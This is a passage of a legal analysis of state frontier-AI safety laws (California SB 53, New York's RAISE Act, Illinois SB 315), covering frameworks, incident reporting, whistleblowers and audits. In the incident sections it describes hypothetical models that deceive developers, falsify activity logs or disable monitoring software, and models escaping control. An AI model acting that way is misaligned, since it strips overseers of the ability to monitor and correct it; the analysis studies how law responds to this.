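10. catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including a model's circumvention of oversight.

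The statute sets no minimum standard for any of the ten topics. The committee's staff wrote that developers would only have to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The July version required a description "in specific detail", but the final text omits those words. A company could therefore probably meet the requirement on outside testing by stating that it uses third parties only in rare cases and explaining when.

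The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework without the state's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### Enforcing the developer's own rules

SB 53 does not prohibit any model. It omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, so whether a release is legal depends largely on what the developer has promised.

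Suppose one company's framework rules out releasing any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards. If the company releases such a model without the test, it violates the statute, even if nobody is harmed. A second company's framework leaves the same decision to its chief executive. That company can release an equally dangerous model without violating the statute, provided that the chief executive approves and the company publishes an honest summary of its assessments. The July version of the bill would have required the second company to explain publicly why it had released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but the enacted law does not.

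The first company could also drop the outside test from its framework before the release. Because it has 30 days to publish a change, the law's text appears to let the change take effect before the public can read it.

This arrangement gives companies a legal reason to promise little, since a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. Bommasani and colleagues argued, by contrast, that if companies must disclose their safety practices and outsiders verify them, a company with weak practices will attract scrutiny, and competition may become a "race to the top". That argument is less persuasive for SB 53 than for the working group's full set of proposals, because the legislature removed the required audits. The law partly answers Anthropic's concern about competitive pressure by preventing a large developer from abandoning its framework altogether, but the developer can still weaken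 it.

The legislature seems to have understood this limit. Its findings state that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the operative sections impose no such duty.

### Reports on released models and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report has seven items, none of which concerns catastrophic risk: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

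Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They may put this in a system card, a technical document many companies already publish with a new model. The committee's staff observed that these documents vary widely in depth, which can give a false impression that some models are safer than others. SB 53 sets the minimum topics to cover but does not prescribe how companies must run or score their tests.

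A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing one. During that time the law relies on confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A large frontier developer must send these to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates disaster response, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

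The public cannot obtain these summaries under California's public records law. The trade groups still objected that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state, and that quarterly reports were unnecessary. The statute restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. Secrecy protects information that an attacker could use, but it also means that the agency is the only outside reader of the summaries, which nobody is required to audit.

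### False statements and redactions

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly declares a model harmless would not qualify for the exemption.

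The ban gives these documents some force because a developer cannot advertise a strict framework and then ignore it. The law otherwise leaves their content to the developer, which can choose to write a modest framework.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 omits the right that SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General to see the unredacted version on request, so the office would have to use its ordinary investigative powers to obtain it. The trade groups wanted no duty to justify redactions, which would have left readers unable to tell whether a developer had removed a protected secret or an embarrassing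 test result.

### The four critical safety incidents

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute defines four kinds of incident, three of which require harm to people or property.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
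| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm on the catastrophic scale: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

If a foreign intelligence service copied the complete weights of a frontier model, this section would not require the developer to tell California unless the theft led to a death or an injury, which might happen a year later. The July version would have made the theft itself reportable. This section also would not require a developer to report a model that escaped its control and destroyed $50 million of data, if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the developer.

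The law requires an early warning only when a model is deceptive outside a test designed to provoke deception. For example, a developer would have to report a model that falsified activity logs while doing ordinary engineering work inside the company, if this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Bommasani and colleagues partly support both positions on this narrow list. They advised states to begin with a tightly defined set of harms because reporting systems in other fields had sometimes collected so many trivial reports that important ones were hard to find. But they also noted that such systems collect reports of near misses and unforeseen hazards as well as injuries. SB 53 makes a theft of weights or a loss of control reportable only if it results in injury, which excludes most near misses in the two categories where they would probably be most informative.

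When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The committee's staff read this as an additional duty, so the report to the Office of Emergency Services would still be due within 15 days. The trade groups complained that a company might not know all the facts by then. The statute largely meets that objection because developers can amend their reports, and the first one needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

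The public may also report incidents, as the working group had recommended. The agency must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. From 1 January 2027 it must also produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies involved.

### Civil penalties and the gap for smaller developers

A large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Only the Attorney General may sue. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that breaks one rule in its framework on 30 different days has committed one violation or 30.

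SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the act, but it provides no civil penalty if one of them hides a fatal loss of control. The Attorney General would have to use other laws, such as the state's general consumer protection statutes. This affects few companies, because training above 10^26 operations is expensive, but a new laboratory with wealthy investors and little revenue could be one of them.

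### The whistleblower's right to sue

SB 53 also adds a chapter to California's Labor Code that applies to frontier developers of every size. A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a danger or violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and it may not punish an employee who makes such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The chapter does not protect disclosures to journalists.

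A "covered employee" is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes most engineers and all contractors, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists contractors among those protected. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the definition. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that AI companies had feared for their trade secrets and that the sponsors wanted a balance. Wiener said he could not recall the details.

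The law protects employees who report a present danger if they have reasonable cause, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still qualify. The newspaper therefore also goes too far when it reports that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred or when they accurately predict a catastrophe. The injury requirement comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which the whistleblower provisions use to determine which employees are covered, not to limit what they may report.

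Other employees have some protection under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report violations of law and which SB 53 expressly preserves. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, which would leave an employee who reported it unprotected. SB 53 closes much of that gap for large developers by making a breach of the framework a violation of the statute, so an ordinary programmer who reports such a breach should have protection under the general law. The new chapter does not protect the same programmer for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, because the programmer is not a covered employee.

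A covered employee can sue without waiting for the Attorney General to act. The employee must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It may also grant a temporary injunction, for example to suspend a dismissal during the case, and an appeal does not automatically pause the injunction. A small frontier developer that faces no civil penalty under SB 53 can still face a lawsuit from its safety staff.

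Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for reporting safety concerns anonymously. They must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and quarterly updates to officers and directors, except any accused in the complaint.

### Federal law, federal contracts and local rules

SB 53 lets a developer comply with the state's incident-reporting section by meeting a federal standard that the Office of Emergency Services has designated. The developer must first declare to the office that it intends to do so. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard does not have to require developers to report to California.

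If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates state law. Guidance documents are normally voluntary, but this means California can enforce a designated one once a developer has chosen it. The arrangement covers only incident reporting. A federal standard could not replace the framework or the transparency report, so a developer would still have those duties unless Congress preempted them.

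The act also states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which would be true anyway under the Supremacy Clause. Its provisions are severable, so if a court strikes one down, the others remain in force.

The exception for federal contracts goes further. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A defense contract might, for instance, forbid a company to disclose anything about tests that it would otherwise have to summarize in a transparency report. The contract would prevail even though Congress had passed no law on the subject. The word "strictly" suggests that the exception applies only if the company cannot obey both, not if doing so is merely inconvenient.

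SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, even if the local rule is stricter. San Francisco, where several of the leading laboratories are based, therefore cannot require the audits that the legislature removed. It can still regulate other matters, such as the city government's own use of chatbots.

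## New York's RAISE Act, from the 2025 bill to the 2027 law

New York's legislature passed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. That version resembled California's vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed a second version, which repeats most of SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some accounts from the winter of the first signing therefore describe the December act as if it contained the second version's terms.

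### The bill of June 2025

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared an AI model without a safety plan to a car without seat belts or airbags. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June (Plural Policy, *S 6953*, 2025). IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* describes the Senate vote as near-unanimous.

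The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) concerned the "training and use" of frontier models. Like SB 1047, it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers counted only the cost of the final training run, not failed runs or smaller experiments, which can add a good deal to a laboratory's spending.

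The bill's duties applied to "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The bill had no revenue test, so a well-funded new laboratory that met these criteria would have had the same duties as Google, even with no customers.

### Models trained on another model's outputs

The bill also covered some much cheaper models, if their developers had made them by distillation. In this technique, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student trains on the teacher's responses to many prompts. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains more information than the chosen token alone. Because the student learns from selected,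 finished answers, it can use a small fraction of the computing and still come close to the teacher on the tasks those answers cover. A law that counts only the student's own training operations will therefore not cover such a model.

Under the June bill, a model distilled from another counted as a frontier model if the original met the main test and the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the figures used for SB 1047 above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the main threshold. Without a minimum cost, one employee could have created another regulated model with a few hundred dollars' worth of distillation.

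The clause applied only where the student model was smaller than the teacher and had "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the bill did not say how to judge this. The clause did not cover a student trained on another student's outputs, because the teacher had to meet the main test itself.

The definition of a large developer restricted the clause much more. Suppose company A trains a frontier model for $150 million and distills it into a smaller one for $6 million. A is a large developer and has duties for both models. Company B has never trained a large model, but it buys access to A's model and distills it for $6 million. B's product is also a frontier model under the bill, but B would have no duties until it had made 17 such models and passed $100 million in spending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes the tension between this spending test,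 which limited the developers covered, and the clause's wider range of models. In practice the clause would mainly have stopped the largest laboratories from avoiding the rules by releasing only distilled versions of their models, and would have done little about newcomers that copied them.

### The ban on unreasonably risky deployment

The June bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in SB 1047, the ban also covered most uses of the model inside the company.

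Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by the developer's use, storage or release of the model. The harm had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

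The bill counted harm from another person's deliberate misuse only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, better security or a safety protocol could reasonably have prevented it. These conditions mattered most for weapons, because their use nearly always involves a human. Any one user is very unlikely to attempt a chemical attack, but an attempt by someone among several hundred million users may be likely. The bill did not make clear whether "probable" referred to the individual or to all users together, and its effect on misuse would have depended largely on the answer.

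Before deployment, the developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and adopt a written safety and security protocol. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, the state could see a version with only the redactions required by federal law. The developer had to keep records of its tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Unlike SB 1047, which imposed several duties before training, New York's bill let a developer begin a training run without meeting any of these requirements.

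Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, the critical failure of controls, unauthorized use, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An event had to be reported if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, along with injunctions and declaratory relief, in which a court states what the law requires. SB 1047 reserved its main penalty for actual harm or an imminent threat. The New York bill had no such condition, so a developer could have owed $10 million for failing to write a protocol.

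### Signed in December, rewritten in March

A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. Governors get around this with chapter amendments. Every bill that becomes law is numbered as a chapter of that year's laws, and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes a newly signed chapter. The governor and the legislative leaders first agree on the changes. The governor then signs the original bill, usually with a memorandum recording the agreement, and the legislature passes the amendment when it returns in the new year. The agreement is political, and no court would compel legislators to keep it.

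The Senate delivered the RAISE bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025, almost six months after it passed, and she signed it on 19 December. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on the condition that the legislature pass the agreed amendments. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

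The amendment, Senate Bill 8828, followed in early January. It passed the second chamber on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a reprint of a law firm's alert. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. Based on the dates alone, the original, stricter text appears to have been in force for eight days before the amendment postponed it to 1 January 2027. The new text replaces the entire old article on that day, so developers will not have to comply with the June version in 2027.

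Hochul reasonably complained that the June bill was not specific enough, since it relied on words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable". But the amendment mostly removed the vague duties instead of clarifying them. For example, it dropped the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, without defining how much risk was unreasonable.

### The campaign against the bill and its sponsor

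Technology companies had six months between the bill's passage and its signature to lobby the governor. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that after this lobbying Hochul proposed scaling the bill back, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year if she signed the original. The order of events suggests that the lobbying had some effect, though it was probably not the only influence. Newsom had signed SB 53 in September, so Hochul had a milder text that another large Democratic state had already adopted.

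The industry also opposed Bores himself, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would spend against him in the Democratic primary. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The announcement came a month before Hochul had to decide on the bill, and other state legislators could see that sponsoring a similar bill might draw the same opposition to their own campaigns.

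The act survived the campaign, but in a much weaker form. In the governor's announcement (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*), Bores said that New York had "defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". He also claimed victory over President Trump's attempt to stop the bill through executive action. That claim is weaker, because the executive order of 11 December did not repeal any state law. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, thanked Hochul on the day she signed and welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce differences among state laws.

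The main changes were:

| Subject | Bill of June 2025 | Law from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing | No separate test |
| Deployment at unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
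| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Records that let outsiders repeat tests | Required | Not required |
| State access to the fuller safety protocol | On request | No equivalent right |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it demonstrably increased risk | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
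| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available | Not mentioned |

Two of the changes widened the law. One lowered the casualty figure. The other, which Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, removed the causation test for misuse. The developer's work now has to contribute materially to the harm, but the misuse no longer has to be a probable consequence of that work. These changes have less effect than they would have had in June because the broader definition now mainly determines what a company must write about and report, and no longer determines which models it may release.

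The amended act also drops the distillation test, so a student model is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. That count includes modifications to an earlier model, but a student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers is a new model, and the teacher's training does not appear to count toward it. A large laboratory could therefore release a distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations without publishing a transparency report, even if the model matched the teacher's most dangerous abilities.

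### What New York copied from California

The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) takes most of its duties from SB 53. The two laws have in substance the same ten framework subjects, transparency reports, rules on false statements and redactions, and list of four critical safety incidents.

New York also copied two weaknesses. The main civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and developers do not have to report a theft of weights that hurts nobody.

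A few differences in wording may matter. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Gluck thinks "handles" may signal a slightly greater expectation that the company puts its processes into practice. The words "in detail" seem more important, because California's legislature removed a similar phrase from SB 53 before passing it. A single sentence stating that the company uses outside testers in rare cases would probably satisfy California, but New York could argue that it does not comply. Companies will presumably publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording may also raise the standard of what Californians can read.

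New York also requires developers to get the agreement of the state's office before departing from the default quarterly schedule for confidential summaries of risk from internal use. California does not require this agreement.

New York left out SB 53's protections for whistleblowers. Employees there have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects workers in any industry, including many contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 covers more people than SB 53's chapter for safety staff, but it does not require a laboratory to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The amended act also lacks California's exception for conflicting federal contracts.

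### Incident reports within 72 hours

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has.

Suppose that on a Monday morning an engineer finds logs suggesting that a model has been disabling the company's monitoring software during ordinary work, in a way that would materially increase catastrophic risk. The company investigates and confirms it on Friday. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the report was due on Thursday morning, before the investigation ended. If the logs could as easily have come from a software fault, the reporting period starts when later evidence makes the belief reasonable. National Law Review advises companies to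 assess whether they have a reasonable belief as they investigate, and to record when they learned each fact.

The second trigger prevents a company from delaying a report by declining to reach a conclusion. It also means early reports will sometimes be wrong, so the act, like California's, lets the developer amend a short initial report.

Like California, New York also requires a 24-hour notice for imminent dangers to life. This notice does not replace the 72-hour report, according to the state's official page, as cited in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

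Like California, New York lets developers follow a designated federal reporting standard instead of the state's. But a developer that does so must send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government, which SB 53 does not require. New York would therefore lose no information by deferring to a federal rule.

The final law keeps the June bill's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents but narrows the definition of a reportable incident. New York will receive reports sooner than California, but far fewer of them than the June bill would have required.

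### Models with a connection to New York

The act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". It therefore covers developers based elsewhere, such as a San Francisco company that offers its model to customers in Brooklyn. SB 53 has no such geographic clause.

For models already on sale across the country, the clause excludes almost nothing. It could matter for models that a company keeps to itself. If a laboratory trains a model in Texas and only its staff in California use it, the model has no obvious connection to New York, and the company would not have to send New York a summary of the risks from its internal use. If engineers in the company's Manhattan office begin to use the same model, it is arguably operating in part in the state. A large developer with no New York office might thus owe the state nothing for an unreleased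 model until the day it goes on sale. (Whether a state may reach conduct beyond its borders in this way is a constitutional question, taken up later.)

The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they engage in academic research on AI models, and it exempts Empire AI, a consortium of universities that runs a computing center with public and private money. SB 53 has neither exemption.

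### The filing requirement and the levy

Section 1428, New York's most distinctive addition, prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, in whole or in part, unless the developer has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs.

The statement must give the company's names, its principal address and its New York offices, and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. Few large public companies have such an owner, so a laboratory that went public might go from naming a dozen investors to naming none. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information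 becomes materially out of date.

The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts. California has nothing similar. The list should let anyone see which companies accept that they are large frontier developers, and it would be easy to notice if a well-known laboratory were missing.

The section resembles a licensing rule because it makes filing a condition of doing business, but it does not let the state refuse a complete statement on the ground that a model is dangerous. After notice and a hearing, the office may impose $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid assessment. Penalties for a full year without filing would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The Attorney General might be able to seek more under section 1427, which sets a penalty of up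 to $1 million for failing to transmit a required document, arguably including a disclosure statement. The Paypers reports that when the state opened registration, a spokesperson declined to say how it would act against companies that did not register.

The act is carelessly drafted in places. The daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines because it classifies only developers as large. A developer might contest a penalty on that ground, but a court would probably interpret the term in light of the rest of the section.

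The levy funds the office. The state must divide the full cost of administering the act among the large frontier developers "in pro rata shares", but the act does not define the basis for those shares. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. Shares based on revenue would put most of the cost on the few technology companies that earn hundreds of billions of dollars. Either way, the office does not depend on the legislature for new tax money each year, which matters because it has to compete with the laboratories for technical staff.

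### Rulemaking and penalties

SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature. New York's office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Examples in section 1429 include information after a critical safety incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California's lack of any broad rulemaking power.

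A rule made under this power could require a company to explain what it changed after an incident, or perhaps to report a theft of model weights that harmed no one. It could hardly lower the threshold of 10^26 operations, because the legislature wrote that number into the statute. The power covers reporting and publication and does not clearly extend to banning a release, so restoring that ban, the central provision of the June bill, would need a new act.

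The Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These are maximums, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes fines as "starting at" $1 million. Section 1427 of the amended text authorizes only a civil penalty, though Gluck also lists injunctive relief. The Attorney General would have to seek an injunction under other state laws, which the act leaves in place.

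### Preparations in autumn 2026

In her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, Hochul proposed the office that will administer the act, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules against them for almost a decade. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes plans for DIGIT to coordinate policy on social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing as well.

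On 21 September Hochul named Marc Gilman, DIGIT's first full-time hire, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Existing department staff were already working on the act, and the state planned to add more people over the following months.

The registration portal opened on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Under the department's guidance, summaries of internal-use risk are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, National Law Review reports. The summary for the first quarter of 2027 would therefore be due by 30 April, unless the company and the office agree on another date.

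On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a State University of New York (SUNY) campus. SUNY (2026) had announced the center in January, with $30 million from private donors and $25 million from the state. It is to bring together about 80 researchers and use Empire AI's computers. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) names Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University as interim directors. The center will test advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks.

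This could supply some of the expertise a new office lacks. A reviewer who has tested a model can notice when the developer's published assessment leaves out an obvious danger. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, and the act does not require a developer to give it access to an unreleased model. DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which might include a center at a state university, though the text does not settle this. Even if the center received them, its researchers would be reading the company's own account of a model they could not run.

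The Attorney General's office has prepared separately. Gurrieri (2026) reports in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* that Letitia James urged workers on 17 September to report dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct by AI developers. They can use a confidential portal, and Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* predicts more complaints from current and former employees as a result. Such tips may be the most practical way for the state to learn that a company has broken its own framework, since the act requires no audits. In November James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit. It belongs to her office's Economic Justice Division and was still hiring lawyers late that month, according to Legal 500, which believes it is the first state enforcement team to work only on AI.

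Hochul has said that she wants to go further. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that at the September press conference she raised the possibility of requiring "kill switches", emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control. SB 1047 included a similar requirement, which developers fought in 2024 because of its effect on models with published weights. DIGIT could probably require companies to disclose whether they have such a mechanism. Requiring them to build one would go beyond reporting and would most likely need another vote of the legislature.

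## Illinois's SB 315 and the move to outside auditors

California's legislature cut independent audits from SB 53, but Illinois adopted them in 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the yearly audit as an obligation absent from the other two states' laws.

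The bill was inactive for about a year but passed quickly in May 2026, with support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) dates it to January 2025 and gives its original title as "BUSINESS-TECH", so it was probably a placeholder at first. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed four amendments between 11 and 21 May. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it six days later by 110 to 0. Eleven of the sponsors were Republicans. According to the Daily Herald, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared the act at its signing to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel.

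### What Illinois took from California and New York

The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definitions as the California and New York laws, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It also repeats their ten framework subjects, transparency reports and four critical safety incidents. Where the two earlier laws differ, Illinois sometimes follows California and sometimes New York. It uses California's looser wording, which requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. It takes the disclosure statement, the levy that pays for administration and the maximum civil penalties from New York. Those penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois requires developers to renew the disclosure statement every year, while New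 York requires it every two years.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to write, publish and follow a framework begins a year later. This delay gives large developers little relief, because California already requires them to have a framework. The penalty section covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" but gives no starting date, so the Illinois Attorney General could argue that it applies to a company that breaks its California framework in 2027. The company would probably have the better argument, because Illinois does not require compliance until 2028.

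### Who must hire an auditor, and who may be one

Section 10(d) requires only large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to perform an independent audit. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit. Because the framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty, an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no period of compliance to examine, and the first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

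The act defines an auditor's independence mainly in financial terms. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor's report must also name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and explain how the firm manages such conflicts.

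These rules clearly exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether they exclude an audit firm that also sells the developer consulting services, because the act does not define "financial interest". The act also does not require developers to change auditors periodically or bar an auditor's staff from taking jobs at the developer after the audit.

No state body licenses or approves the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

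### What the auditor sees and what the public learns

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may impose security rules. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing material.

Those restrictions may conflict with another part of the same subsection, which requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the professional rules for auditing financial statements, which normally require auditors to keep working papers that support their conclusions. An auditor barred from taking notes would struggle to do so. The act does not say which provision prevails.

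The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

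Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency that administers the act. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

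The act gives the state no automatic right to the unredacted audit report. The agency and the Attorney General can see the report on request, but still with the permitted redactions, so this version adds little to the copy they already have. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation.

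A developer that skips the audit faces the ordinary civil penalty. An unfavorable report carries no separate penalty, but an auditor's finding that a developer broke its framework would supply much of the Attorney General's case. The act sets no penalty for careless work by auditors.

### Auditing compliance and testing safety

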